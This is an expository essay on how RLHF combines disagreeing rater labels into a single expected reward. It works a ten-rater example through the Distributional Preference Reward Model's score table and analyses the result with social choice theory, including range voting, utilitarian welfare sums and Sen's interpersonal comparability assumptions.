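# What averaging rater preferences into one expected reward assumes

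## From rater labels to one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People mark answers as good or bad, or mark one as better than another. A second model learns to predict those marks, and the language model then learns to write answers with high predicted marks. ChatGPT made the method famous in late 2022, and developers still use it alongside newer methods.

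The reward combines many people's judgements of an answer into one number. Because people disagree, combining their judgements requires deciding how much one person's approval counts against another's objection. A common way to do this is to score each judgement and take the average. Averaging, which economists would recognise as a utilitarian sum, is one of several rules for reaching a group decision. It relies on assumptions about how far different people's judgements can be placed on a common scale.

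### The pipeline

The text a user types is the prompt, and the text the language model returns is a response. A rater is a real or simulated person whose judgements of responses are used to train the model. The policy is the language model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the basic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they generate responses from the policy (the model being trained), score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy towards higher scores. Present-day training adds a separate stage for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer without a rater. RLHF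 is used for what a program cannot check, much of which is style and subtle preference.

Training uses a reward model because raters cannot read everything the policy writes. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each pair of prompt and response. It learns from little data relative to what it must score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it must generalise from rated responses to unseen ones, from the collected prompts to new ones, and from the sampled raters to a wider population of users.

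Most raters never assign a score or a category. They see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Some forms offer a finer scale, say eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but as Lambert notes, trainers have often reduced the answer to a plain choice anyway. To turn choices into scores they use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response i a score r(i) and sets

P(a rater prefers i to j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

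The second form is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance. Only gaps matter, since adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater chose.

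The formula has no term for which rater made each choice. Suppose there are only two responses and 60 of 100 raters prefer the first. The fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A single rater who picked the first response 60% of the time would produce the same gap. Halpern and colleagues write that the usual reading of such data treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. They also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted scores rank responses by the Borda count, a voting rule.

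Averaging ratings discards the disagreement between raters, which can be substantial. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which several people rated the same response from 0 to 4. On helpfulness, the ratings of 43.49% of the responses spanned at least two points, and 24.34% of the responses had both low and high ratings. Raters disagreed far less about harmlessness in a second dataset, MultiPref, agreeing fully on 87.11% of the examples. These figures cannot separate people who want different things from people who misread the instructions, but they make it hard to treat the spread as minor noise around one true value.

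### Six categories and a score table

One response to this problem was to ask raters for a category and to keep the whole spread of their answers for as long as possible. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system, the Distributional Preference Reward Model. It is a good example because every step from label to reward is explicit.

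A rater first judged whether a response was helpful, neutral helpful or not helpful, and then whether it was harmless or harmful. A "neutral helpful" response had the necessary information but not much value beyond it. The two judgements together gave six categories, each with a score.

| Category | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral helpful, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
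| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral helpful, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

Li and colleagues defined the labels in words but gave no argument for the numbers. Under these numbers, for instance, a harmless but unhelpful response is exactly as bad as a harmful but helpful one. For harmless responses, the drop from "neutral helpful" to "not helpful" is also three times as large as the drop from "helpful" to "neutral helpful".

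In the second step, Li and colleagues computed the rater distribution, which is the share of raters who put the response in each category. If nine raters in ten choose the first category and one chooses the second, the distribution is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0). When a new rating arrived, they recomputed the shares with one more rater in the total. They called this a Bayesian update, though the arithmetic is a running average that weights every rater equally. When all the ratings fell in one category, they moved a small amount of probability (0.001 in their example) to the next most likely one so that the reward model would not learn to be overconfident.

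The reward model then learned to predict this distribution from the prompt and the response. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for this task, doesn't account for how far apart the categories' scores are. For the distribution above, two wrong predictions might both get the 0.9 right, but one puts the remaining 0.1 on "not helpful, harmless" and the other puts it on "not helpful, harmful". Cross-entropy gives both predictions the same loss. Li and colleagues instead used an optimal-transport loss, which multiplies each amount of probability moved between two categories by the difference between their scores. The loss is the smallest total that turns the predicted distribution into the true one. It is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for the first prediction and 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 for the second.

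So the score table does two jobs. It fixes which errors the reward model works hardest to avoid, and it also turns the predicted distribution into a reward. That last step is a weighted sum, with each category's score multiplied by its predicted share:

expected reward = share(1) × score(1) + … + share(6) × score(6).

Up to this point the system has kept the disagreement. Here it goes, and the policy trains on the single number that is left.

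### Three responses and ten raters

A small example shows what the sum does. Ten raters judge three responses to the same prompt, using the categories and scores above.

| Response | Labels | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Raters 1–8: helpful, harmless (1). Raters 9–10: not helpful, harmless (−1) | 0.6 |
| B | All ten: neutral helpful, harmless (0.5) | 0.5 |
| C | Raters 1–6: helpful, harmless (1). Raters 7–10: not helpful, harmful (−3) | −0.6 |

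For A the sum is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and for C it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6. Response A pleases eight of the ten raters a lot and fails the other two. All ten find B acceptable, but none loves it. C gets the highest possible score from six raters and the lowest possible from the other four. The average puts A narrowly ahead of B, with C far behind.

To justify their reward theoretically, Li and colleagues stated that a response gets a higher reward than another if a larger percentage of the population favours it. This is false in the ordinary sense of "favours", because six out of ten raters place C in a better category than B, yet C's reward is 1.1 lower. The proof instead measures how favoured a response is by the transport cost of turning its distribution into a unanimous "helpful, harmless". Since the top score is 1, that cost is always 1 minus the expected reward, which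 gives 0.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.6 for C. The proposition holds under that definition, but only because the definition relies on the same average the proposition was meant to justify.

### What the experiments tested

Li and colleagues acknowledged that they had no real crowd data, so the category labels in their training data came from a commercial language model rather than people. They started from 12,000 pairs of responses in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, where a human had already marked the better response in each pair. For every response, they instructed the model to represent "a wide range of people's thoughts" and to spread 100% over the six categories. The same model then played seven characters, including a strict scientist, an impulsive teenager and a plain "helpful assistant", and each character's label could be added to the distribution as a further rating.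 This yielded 24,000 distributions, one per response. Li and colleagues used the original human choices only in the instructions, where they told the model to expect a worse distribution for the rejected response.

They trained a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters on these data and used it to train three larger language models: two sizes of OPT and one of Llama 2, both open model families from Meta. Each language model had five versions: one without reinforcement learning, one trained with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, and three trained with distributional reward models that used different losses (cross-entropy, a Wasserstein distance closely related to optimal transport, and the optimal-transport loss itself).

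The most informative test used prompts from a different dataset and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Human judges compared responses from the five versions, each of which would come out best 20% of the time by chance. The optimal-transport version came out best 29.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the Bradley-Terry version. The Wasserstein version got 21.9%, the cross-entropy version 17.8%, and the version without reinforcement learning 13.6%. Li and colleagues did not report how many people judged the responses, so it is hard to say how much of the spread is due to chance. The optimal-transport version also came first with every character when the commercial language model judged in character, with between 24.6% and 31.3%. This evidence is weaker because a language model of the same kind had also supplied the training labels.

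The trained reward model also estimated how a crowd would label the new responses. For the smaller OPT model, the predicted share of "helpful, harmless" labels rose from 23.5% without reinforcement learning to 30.0% with the optimal-transport version. This increase mostly confirms that the policy learned to raise the score it was trained to raise.

These results don't show whether averaging is a good rule, because all three distributional versions used the same score table and the same weighted sum. The gap between 17.8% and 29.7%, if it is real, comes from the training loss. Comparing them with the Bradley-Terry version doesn't isolate the effect of averaging either, because that version also used different labels and a different loss. The cross-entropy version, which used the full six-category average, did barely better with human judges than Bradley-Terry. An experiment to test the rule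 would hold the predicted distributions fixed and change only the formula that turns them into a reward. Li and colleagues did not run one, though they suggested that future work might train the policy directly on the distribution, without reducing it to a single number.

Later systems have mostly kept the average. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that can represent a distribution of any shape, including one with separate clusters of high and low ratings, but used its mean as the reward for RLHF. To pick the best of several finished responses, they also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, which penalizes responses with uncertain or contested scores. This beat the plain mean in every setting they reported, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The benchmarks measured agreement with reference answers and preferences, so the small gain is a sign of better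 prediction and has little to do with fairness between raters.

The same arithmetic is also used with AI judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained policies on scores from language models that rated each response from 1 to 5. They used the probability a judge gave to each rating to compute the expected rating, again a weighted sum. Here the distribution reflects one judge's uncertainty rather than disagreement among raters, but the formula treats both the same way. When they simply averaged two judges, the trained policy scored 0.307 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, between the results for the two judges alone (0.296 and 0.338). They noted that where judges strongly disagree, the average reflects neither judge's actual assessment. Leaving out the roughly 5% of responses with the sharpest disagreement raised the score to 0.347. This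 is sensible if disagreement means that the measurement failed, but if the two judges represent people with different interests, the policy learns nothing from the cases where those interests conflict.

### From the reward to the policy

The policy does not simply maximise the reward. A reward model is only reliable near the kind of text it has seen, and a policy that chases its score without restraint can drift into odd responses that score well and read badly. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. For a fixed prompt, write p(y) for the policy's probability of response y, q(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is to choose p so as to maximise

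Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)).

The first sum is the reward the policy earns on average over its own responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of drifting. (Some authors use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimise:

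Σ p(y) log( p(y) / [q(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1. Call its total over all responses Z, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution t(y). The quantity to minimise is then the divergence of p from t, minus log Z. Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when p equals t. So the best policy is

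p(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Real training only approximates this, since no one can list every possible response. Li and colleagues, for example, used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps using sampled responses.

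Z cancels in the odds between any two responses. In the example, the reward gap between A and B is 0.1, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.1/β). This factor is about 1.1 when β is 1, which few users would notice, and about 2.7 when β is 0.1. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, an error in combining raters that looked minor in the reward can move a lot of probability in the policy. Adding the same constant to every score in the table does not change the policy, while doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

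## What an average of ratings can mean

In the example, response A averaged 0.6 and response B averaged 0.5. The 0.6 could be an estimate of how good A is, in which case the two dissatisfied raters (or the eight satisfied ones) made a mistake. It could be the result of a vote that A won by a small margin. Or it could be a judgement that the ten raters, taken together, are better off with A than with B. The arithmetic is the same in every case, but the interpretation determines what a dissenting label means and when averaging goes wrong.

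### An estimate of one shared quality

Suppose a response has a quality q that is the same for everybody, and each rater reports q plus an error. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of n reports typically misses q by about σ/√n, so the average of forty reports misses by about half as much as the average of ten. Adding raters does not reduce an error they all share, such as a liking for long answers.

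This works when the quality is a number and the reports scatter around it, but it works less well for labels. Suppose each rater independently picks a response's true category 70% of the time, and the true category is one of the two its raters used, each equally likely at the start. For A, eight labels against two favour "helpful, harmless" by (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161 to 1, so the best estimate of A's score is about 0.99, not 0.6. For C, six labels against four give odds of about 5.4 to 1 and an estimate of 0.38, whereas the weighted sum gave −0.6. So if dissenting labels are mistakes, the average gives them far too much weight.

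Averaging makes sense if the goal is to estimate the average score that a whole population would give. The ten raters are then a small sample of that population. A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, so their average has a standard error of about 0.25, more than twice A's lead over B.

### A vote on a bounded scale

Treating the average as the result of a vote doesn't require assuming that the options have a true quality. Under range voting, each voter gives every option a number between 0 and 1, and the option with the highest total wins. The scores in the table can be converted to this scale by adding 3 to each and dividing the result by 4. A then averages 0.9, B 0.875 and C 0.6, in the same order as before. However, voters under range voting choose their own numbers, whereas raters choose labels that the designers' score table converts to numbers.

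Economists have worked out which conditions single out this rule. Pivato (2014), in *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, uses six. Anonymity and neutrality require equal treatment of voters and of options. *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*, a web page from a site about the method, explains the other four in plain terms:

- Reinforcement: if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same option, the combined group must choose it too.
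- Overwhelming majority: with enough copies of one group added to the electorate, that group gets its way, and everyone else can only break its ties.
- No minority overrides: a single voter must not always be able to change the outcome.
- Maximal expressiveness: the rule's ballots include those of any rival that meets the other conditions, and it agrees with the rival whenever voters keep to the rival's ballots.

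The scale is bounded to prevent a minority of raters from overriding the rest. With scores between −3 and 1, one rater in ten can move the average by at most 0.4. Without a lower limit, a single rater could lower any response's average as far as they liked by entering a large enough negative number.

Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, derives range voting in a different way, for a fixed group of at least three voters who give scores between 0 and 1.

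| Axiom | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Anonymity | Swapping scores between voters changes nothing |
| Strong Pareto | If every voter scores x at least as high as y, and one scores it higher, x ranks above y |
| Continuity | Small changes in the scores do not make the ranking jump |
| Separability | Voters who score x and y equally have no influence on which ranks higher |
| Contraction invariance | Tied options stay tied if every score shrinks by the same factor |
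| Symmetry invariance | Tied options stay tied if every score s becomes 1 − s |

The first four axioms imply that the rule applies a continuous, increasing function to each score and adds up the results. Macé calls such a rule additively separable. The last two axioms require the function to be a straight line, so the rule adds the scores themselves.

The case for averaging depends mostly on separability. In the comparison of A with C, this axiom means that only raters 7 to 10 should count, because raters 1 to 6 gave both responses the top score. Macé describes violations of separability as odd and uses the axiom to argue against a rule based on median grades. But someone who cares how benefits are spread has a reason to reject separability, since the importance of a gain for rater 9 may depend on how well the other nine are doing.

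The case for adding is harder to make when there are only a few grades. Macé gives an example, adapted from earlier work, with two voters and four grades. The ranking places the grade pair (2, 2) above (1, 3), (1, 4) above (2, 3), and (3, 3) above (2, 4). It satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and separability, but no score table v can reproduce it, because adding the three inequalities would require v(1) + 2v(2) + 2v(3) + v(4) to be smaller than itself.

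Macé therefore uses another axiom for finite grades, called compensation. If one voter raises an option by one grade and another lowers it by one grade, its position must not change. Together with strong Pareto, this yields evaluative voting, in which the grades count as 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The score table that Li and colleagues used fails this test. All ten raters labeled B "neutral helpful and harmless", giving it an average of 0.5. If one rater moved up to "helpful" and another moved down to "not helpful", the average would fall to 0.4. Their rule is additively separable, but it is not evaluative voting. Their six categories have five distinct scores, which would be 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3 if they were equally spaced over the same range. With those scores, A and C would keep their averages of 0.6 and −0.6, but B's would drop from 0.5 to 0. A's lead over B would grow from 0.1 to 0.6 without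 any rater changing a label.

A vote also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Macé notes that with two options, a voter who wants to win gives their favourite the highest score and the other option the lowest. In a contest between B and C, the six raters who prefer C would then give it 1 and give B −3, and the other four would do the reverse. C would average −0.6 and B −1.4, so C would win, as it would under majority rule. But in an experiment Macé cites from the 2012 French presidential election, many voters used the intermediate grades. Raters paid by the task have little reason to exaggerate, though users who know their ratings influence a product they rely on may have more.

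### A judgement about welfare

The expected reward looks like a sum over categories, but it is equally a sum over people. Write s(k) for the score of category k, n(k) for the number of raters who put response y there, and u(i, y) for the score of the category that rater i chose. Grouping the n raters by category gives

(1/n) Σ over raters u(i, y) = (1/n) Σ over categories n(k) s(k) = Σ over categories share(k) s(k).

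For A, the sum over people is (8 × 1 + 2 × (−1)) / 10, again 0.6. If u(i, y) measures how well the response serves rater i, the left-hand side is the utilitarian sum divided by the number of raters. Each rater has weight 1/n, and for a fixed group, dividing by n does not change the ranking of responses.

Treating the average rating as a measure of welfare assumes that a category's score stands for the same benefit or harm in every rater's life, which is a strong claim about comparing people. It also assumes that the label is about the rater's interests. Li and colleagues defined a helpful response as one that "accurately and usefully addresses the human's question or task". The human here is the person who asked, so a rater's label measures welfare only to the extent that the rater can stand in for a user.

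The welfare reading can also allow for error. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that in a large enough population with certain statistical regularities, one can often estimate the utilitarian sum accurately from very noisy data about people's utilities and how they compare from person to person. The average label may therefore measure the group's welfare well even if each label is a poor measure of its rater's welfare. But this result requires a large population, so it does not apply to a response rated by only ten people.

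Under this reading, recruiting raters becomes a moral decision, because the mix of raters determines which response wins. If A fails a share d of raters, its average is (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d, which exceeds B's 0.5 only when d is below 25%. Compared with B, A is worse by 1.5 for each dissatisfied rater and better by 0.5 for each satisfied one, so one dissatisfied rater offsets three satisfied ones. A therefore wins with two dissatisfied raters in ten, but with three its average drops to 0.4 and B wins.

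Suppose people like raters 9 and 10 make up 30% of a model's users but only 20% of its raters. The average picks A, although B serves the users better by the same standard. A developer who knows the true share can correct this by counting each of those two raters 1.5 times and each of the others 0.875 times. This correction cannot help a group that supplies no raters, because it has no ratings to reweight. Even with random recruitment, if 30% of users are dissatisfied, a sample of ten will contain two or fewer of them about 38% of the time, and the average will then favour A.

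### Why the average is not majority rule

Majority rule would put C ahead of B, since six of the ten raters prefer C. But each of those six gains only 0.5 from C, while each of the other four loses 3.5, so one objector offsets seven supporters in the average. C would have the higher average only if fewer than one rater in eight objected.

This is the case that breaks Li and colleagues' Proposition 3.3, the claim that wider favour means a higher reward. Their Theorem 3.4 rests on the same transport cost. It states that one response has at least as high a reward as another exactly when its distribution is at least as close to a unanimous "helpful, harmless". Every rater outside the top category has to move into it, so there is only one possible transport plan. Its cost is

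Σ share(k) (1 − s(k)) = 1 − Σ share(k) s(k),

because the shares add up to 1. The theorem is correct, but all it establishes is that a higher average goes with a lower value of 1 minus the average. Li and colleagues concluded from it that training for the expected reward means training for responses that the population favours more.

The same proof works for any score table with a top score of 1. With a milder table of 1, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, C now averages 0.52 and beats B. Theorem 3.4 holds for both tables, so it gives no reason to prefer either as a measure of popular favour.

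A weaker version of the proposition is true. Suppose that at every level of the scale, the share of raters who place x at that level or higher is at least as large as the share for y, and at some level it is larger. Then x has the higher average under every score table that keeps the levels in the same order. This is true of A compared with C, since 80% of raters put A at the top and 60% put C there, while 100% put A at −1 or better and 60% put C there. It is not true of either item in the pairs A and B or B and C, so which has the higher average depends on the scores in the table.

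Majority rule and the average can still pick the same best response. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and A is one in the example. It beats B by eight raters to two and C by four to none, with six indifferent. Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, shows that if utilities in a population satisfy a certain statistical condition, a Condorcet winner exists and also maximises the utilitarian sum. The two rules rank B and C differently because the minority's scores for them differ far more than the majority's do.

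Supporters of range voting consider this a merit. *The "Majority criterion" and Range Voting*, from the same site as the list of definitions above, describes an election in which 51 voters give X 99 points and Y 50, while 49 voters give Y 99 points and X none. Y wins by 7,401 points to 5,049, and the page defends the result as an escape from the "tyranny of the majority". The defence is reasonable where voters report how strongly they feel, but the reward model's raters don't. The four objectors chose a label for C, and the ratio of seven to one came from the score table.

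### What raters are there to do

How to read an average rating depends partly on why the developer asked people for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, called extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' standards to cases the designers don't have time to judge. In the evidence role, they provide information about something independent of the designers, which may be a fact or a community's opinion. In the authority role, their judgement counts because they belong to a group that represents the public and whose decisions the developer has agreed to accept.

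How to handle disagreement depends on the raters' role. If raters extend the designers' views or report on a matter of fact, disagreement is mostly error, and Coyne thinks a simple yes-or-no result is usually enough. If they report on a community's views, the developer also wants to know how those views are distributed, so the result should keep the proportions. If the raters act as an authority, Coyne holds that the choice of rule needs a further moral argument, with majority rule as one starting point. Removing raters for disagreeing with the designers makes sense when their role is to extend the designers' views, but it defeats the purpose of a representative panel.

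Of the rater roles in Coyne's framework, extension and factual evidence fit the reading of the average as an estimate, evidence about a community fits the reading as a poll, and authority fits the reading as a vote. None directly fits the reading as a measure of welfare, because a rater can have expertise or a right to be heard even if the label doesn't record how the response affects that rater. A developer who defends the average on utilitarian grounds therefore also needs to claim that the labels track people's interests, which isn't part of Coyne's framework.

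Published systems differ on this. Coyne classes OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, under extension, because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and screened prospective raters for agreement with the researchers. In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped for a "wisdom of the crowd", which Coyne classes under evidence. Jury learning, proposed in 2022, comes under authority. The developer states which groups should decide a case and in what proportions, and so openly chooses the weights that ordinary sampling leaves implicit.

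Li and colleagues' procedure best fits the view that ratings are evidence about community standards. They asked a language model how a diverse group of people would perceive each response, in effect asking it to predict a poll. But their labels also cover incorrect and misleading information, about which the people polled can be wrong. Coyne would split such a task. Deciding whether a medicine dose is correct requires evidence about facts, deciding whether a phrase is offensive requires evidence about community standards, and deciding whether a model should take a side in a political controversy requires authority. A developer cannot treat these questions differently with a single table that scores helpfulness and harmlessness together.

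This framework is limited because Coyne works from how designers describe and build their systems. That can show that a design conflicts with its stated purpose, but not what raters had in mind. Coyne points out that an instruction to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves open whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Ten raters could therefore answer three different questions, and Coyne calls for interviews to find out which ones they answer.

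### Error or real disagreement

Wang and colleagues found that repeated ratings often split into separate clusters. If disagreement were mostly error around one true value, the ratings should usually bunch around a single point. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, the helpfulness ratings split for 28.20% of responses. In MultiPref, where people compared two responses, the figure was 37.23% for overall preference and 34.37% for helpfulness. An average can fall between two clusters, at a score that no rater gave.

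These counts are weaker evidence of conflicting values than they look, because gaps appear by chance when there are few raters. Suppose three people rate a response from 0 to 4, and each independently picks the middle grade with probability 40%, the grades next to it with 20% each and the extremes with 10% each. This distribution has only one peak, yet about 40% of such trios would leave a grade unused between their lowest and highest ratings. Wang and colleagues did not compare their counts with such a baseline. Correctness is also mostly a matter of fact, yet its ratings formed clusters in 27.79% of cases, almost as often as ratings of helpfulness. Some of those clusters probably separate people who spotted an error from people who missed it.

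Two other findings make it unlikely that the disagreement is pure chance. Raters mostly agreed about harmlessness in MultiPref, so the rating form alone does not produce the splits, and the disagreement was partly predictable from the text. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained predicted several separate peaks for 37.6% of the responses whose human helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63.2% of the responses that received both low and high ratings. Careless slips spread evenly over all responses would not give this pattern, but ambiguous responses might, whether raters disagreed about values or just found the responses hard to judge.

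A more direct check is to ask the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in two datasets with 100-point scales, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items (about 20%). One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where raters judged how harmful prompts were, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons between prompts with the same meaning but different wording. One rater scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

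Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 of the PRISM cases, all with identical text, by likely cause. They attributed 25 to raters with no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to faults such as careless reading and one to a real but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions describe only inconsistent ratings. The sorting also relied on their judgement of the content. The cases show that some labels would change if the developer asked again, but not how common this is across RLHF data.

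Averaging also doesn't simply cancel out these inconsistencies. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

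Whether to drop unreliable raters depends on what the average is taken to mean. If it is an estimate, dropping them is ordinary good practice. If it is a vote or a welfare judgement, dropping them means their votes or interests no longer count, even though a response can still serve or damage the interests of someone who answers a questionnaire erratically. Here, it would mostly remove people with a more permissive view of harm.

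Asking raters 9 and 10 about A again would therefore help, but it would not show whether all ten raters mean the same thing by "helpful". If the two changed their labels, the developer would have reason to doubt the first ones. Even if they repeated them, they might be looking for practical steps, for example, while the other eight wanted background information. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that consistency checks cannot detect this difference, because each rater applies a private definition reliably. If the definitions did differ, the developer would need to rewrite the instructions and collect the labels again before choosing a rule to combine them.

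## What the average assumes about comparing people

Even if the ten raters share one definition of "helpful", the average still sets rater 9's loss against rater 1's gain. Anyone who reads it as a judgement about welfare has to explain why the two are comparable. The average depends on how large the loss is relative to the gain, but not on which of the two raters is worse off. That ratio comes from the score table, although no one has measured it.

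### Changes that lose no information

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen worked out a method for this kind of question. Kenneth Arrow had earlier studied group decisions that use only each person's ranking of the options. Sen instead gave each person a utility function u(i, x), a number for how good option x is for person i. Part of that number may reflect only the choice of scale, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Sen's method is to list the changes to people's utilities that lose no information, and to require that none of them change the group's ranking. Otherwise, the ranking would depend on the choice of scale.

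The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the main versions as formulas. In the table below, u is a rater's utility for a response, f is an increasing function, and a is a positive number. A small i marks a function or number that may differ between raters.

| Assumption | Changes that lose no information | What the numbers still show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal non-comparability | u becomes fᵢ(u) | Which response each rater prefers |
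| Cardinal non-comparability | u becomes aᵢu + bᵢ | Also how one rater's gains compare with each other |
| Level comparability | u becomes f(u) | Which response each rater prefers, and who is worse off |
| Unit comparability | u becomes au + bᵢ | How one rater's gain compares with another's loss |
| Full comparability | u becomes au + b | Both who is worse off and how gains compare |

The more changes to the numbers are permitted, the less information the numbers carry, so fewer rules pass. Ordinal non-comparability is the hardest test because it permits any change that preserves each person's own ranking.

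### Shifting and stretching a rater's scores

The average does not need level comparability, because adding any constant to all of one rater's scores changes every response's average by the same amount. If rater 9 were simply a happier person and gave every response 10 more points, each average would rise by 1. A would then have 1.6 and B 1.5, so A would still lead by 0.1.

This holds only if the same people rate both responses. If one panel rated A and another rated B, adding a constant to one person's ratings on the first panel would change A's average but not B's, and a good response could get a low average because its panel was harsh. Using different panels for different prompts is less of a problem, since the policy's odds depend only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

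Now double the scores of raters 9 and 10 instead:

A: (8 × 1 + 2 × (−2)) / 10 = 0.4

B: (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.6

Doubling the two raters' scores makes B win, although all ten raters still prefer the same response as before and the relative spacing of each rater's categories hasn't changed. An increase of one third is enough to erase A's lead. So the average needs unit comparability.

The average also needs more than a ranking of gains and losses by size. Under the score table, raters 9 and 10 each lose 1.5 if the model gives A rather than B, and the other eight each gain 0.5. Knowing only that each loss is bigger than each gain doesn't settle which response wins. Four raters gain for each one who loses, so A wins only if a loss is less than four times a gain. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, proved that if a rule may use only the ranking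 of gains and losses between the two options in question, and also meets conditions like Arrow's, it has to add up the utilities of two people with equal weight and ignore everyone else. Comparisons with further options can determine the missing ratios, but then those options influence how the first two rank.

A developer does not have to claim that all raters' units are exactly equal. Sen also studied partial comparability, and Roberts quotes Sen's example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of all the other Romans. In that spirit, one can let units differ between raters up to some limit and rank two responses only when every permitted choice of units gives the same answer. In the example:

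- A stays ahead of C whatever the units, because no rater scores C higher.
- B stays ahead of C unless some raters' units are more than about 4.7 times as large as others'.
- A stays ahead of B only if no rater's unit is more than a third larger than another's.

Someone who thinks that one user may have twice as much at stake as another can still rank C last, but has no grounds for choosing between A and B.

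### Two assumptions in one score table

The score table depends on two assumptions that people often confuse. The first is that, for a single rater, the drop from "neutral helpful" to "not helpful" is three times the drop from "helpful" to "neutral helpful". This assumes cardinal utility. The second is that a drop of 1.5 is the same loss for rater 9 as for rater 1.

Cardinal utility can hold without a common unit. A nurse and a student who ask about a medicine dose might both regard the larger drop as three times the smaller one, but either drop could matter far more to the nurse, who is about to give the medicine. Under level comparability, each label stands for the same level of benefit in everyone's life, but nobody can say how far apart the levels are. The average fails in this case too. Raising "neutral helpful" from 0.5 to 0.7 for all ten raters preserves the order of the categories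 and the common scale, yet B then averages 0.7 and beats A.

Li and colleagues stipulated both assumptions by giving each label the same score, whoever chose it. Using the same scores for every rater in fact assumes full comparability, because it also makes levels equal across raters, although the sum doesn't depend on that equality.

Economists disagree about how far anyone can justify such a step. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) quote a 2008 text by Myles, who held that only the two non-comparable cases have a formal basis in people's preferences and that anything beyond them takes "an increasing degree of pure faith". But welfare can mean something other than preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpersonal comparisons are hardest to justify if welfare is a feeling that only its owner has, and easier if it is an objective state. An outsider can compare whether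 two users ended up with the correct dose, but would find it much harder to compare how annoyed they were by a useless answer.

### Doing without comparisons

It would be convenient to avoid the problem by choosing a rule that never compares one rater with another. Arrow's theorem closes off most of that route. In Sen's framework, Arrow's conditions are the following:

- The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever the raters' utilities are.
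- If every rater is better off with x than with y, x ranks above y (weak Pareto).
- The ranking of x and y depends only on the raters' utilities for x and y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single rater's strict preferences always decide the ranking.

With at least two raters and three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions under ordinal non-comparability. Sen proved that the same is true under cardinal non-comparability, where the sizes of each rater's own gaps between options are known but cannot be compared across raters.

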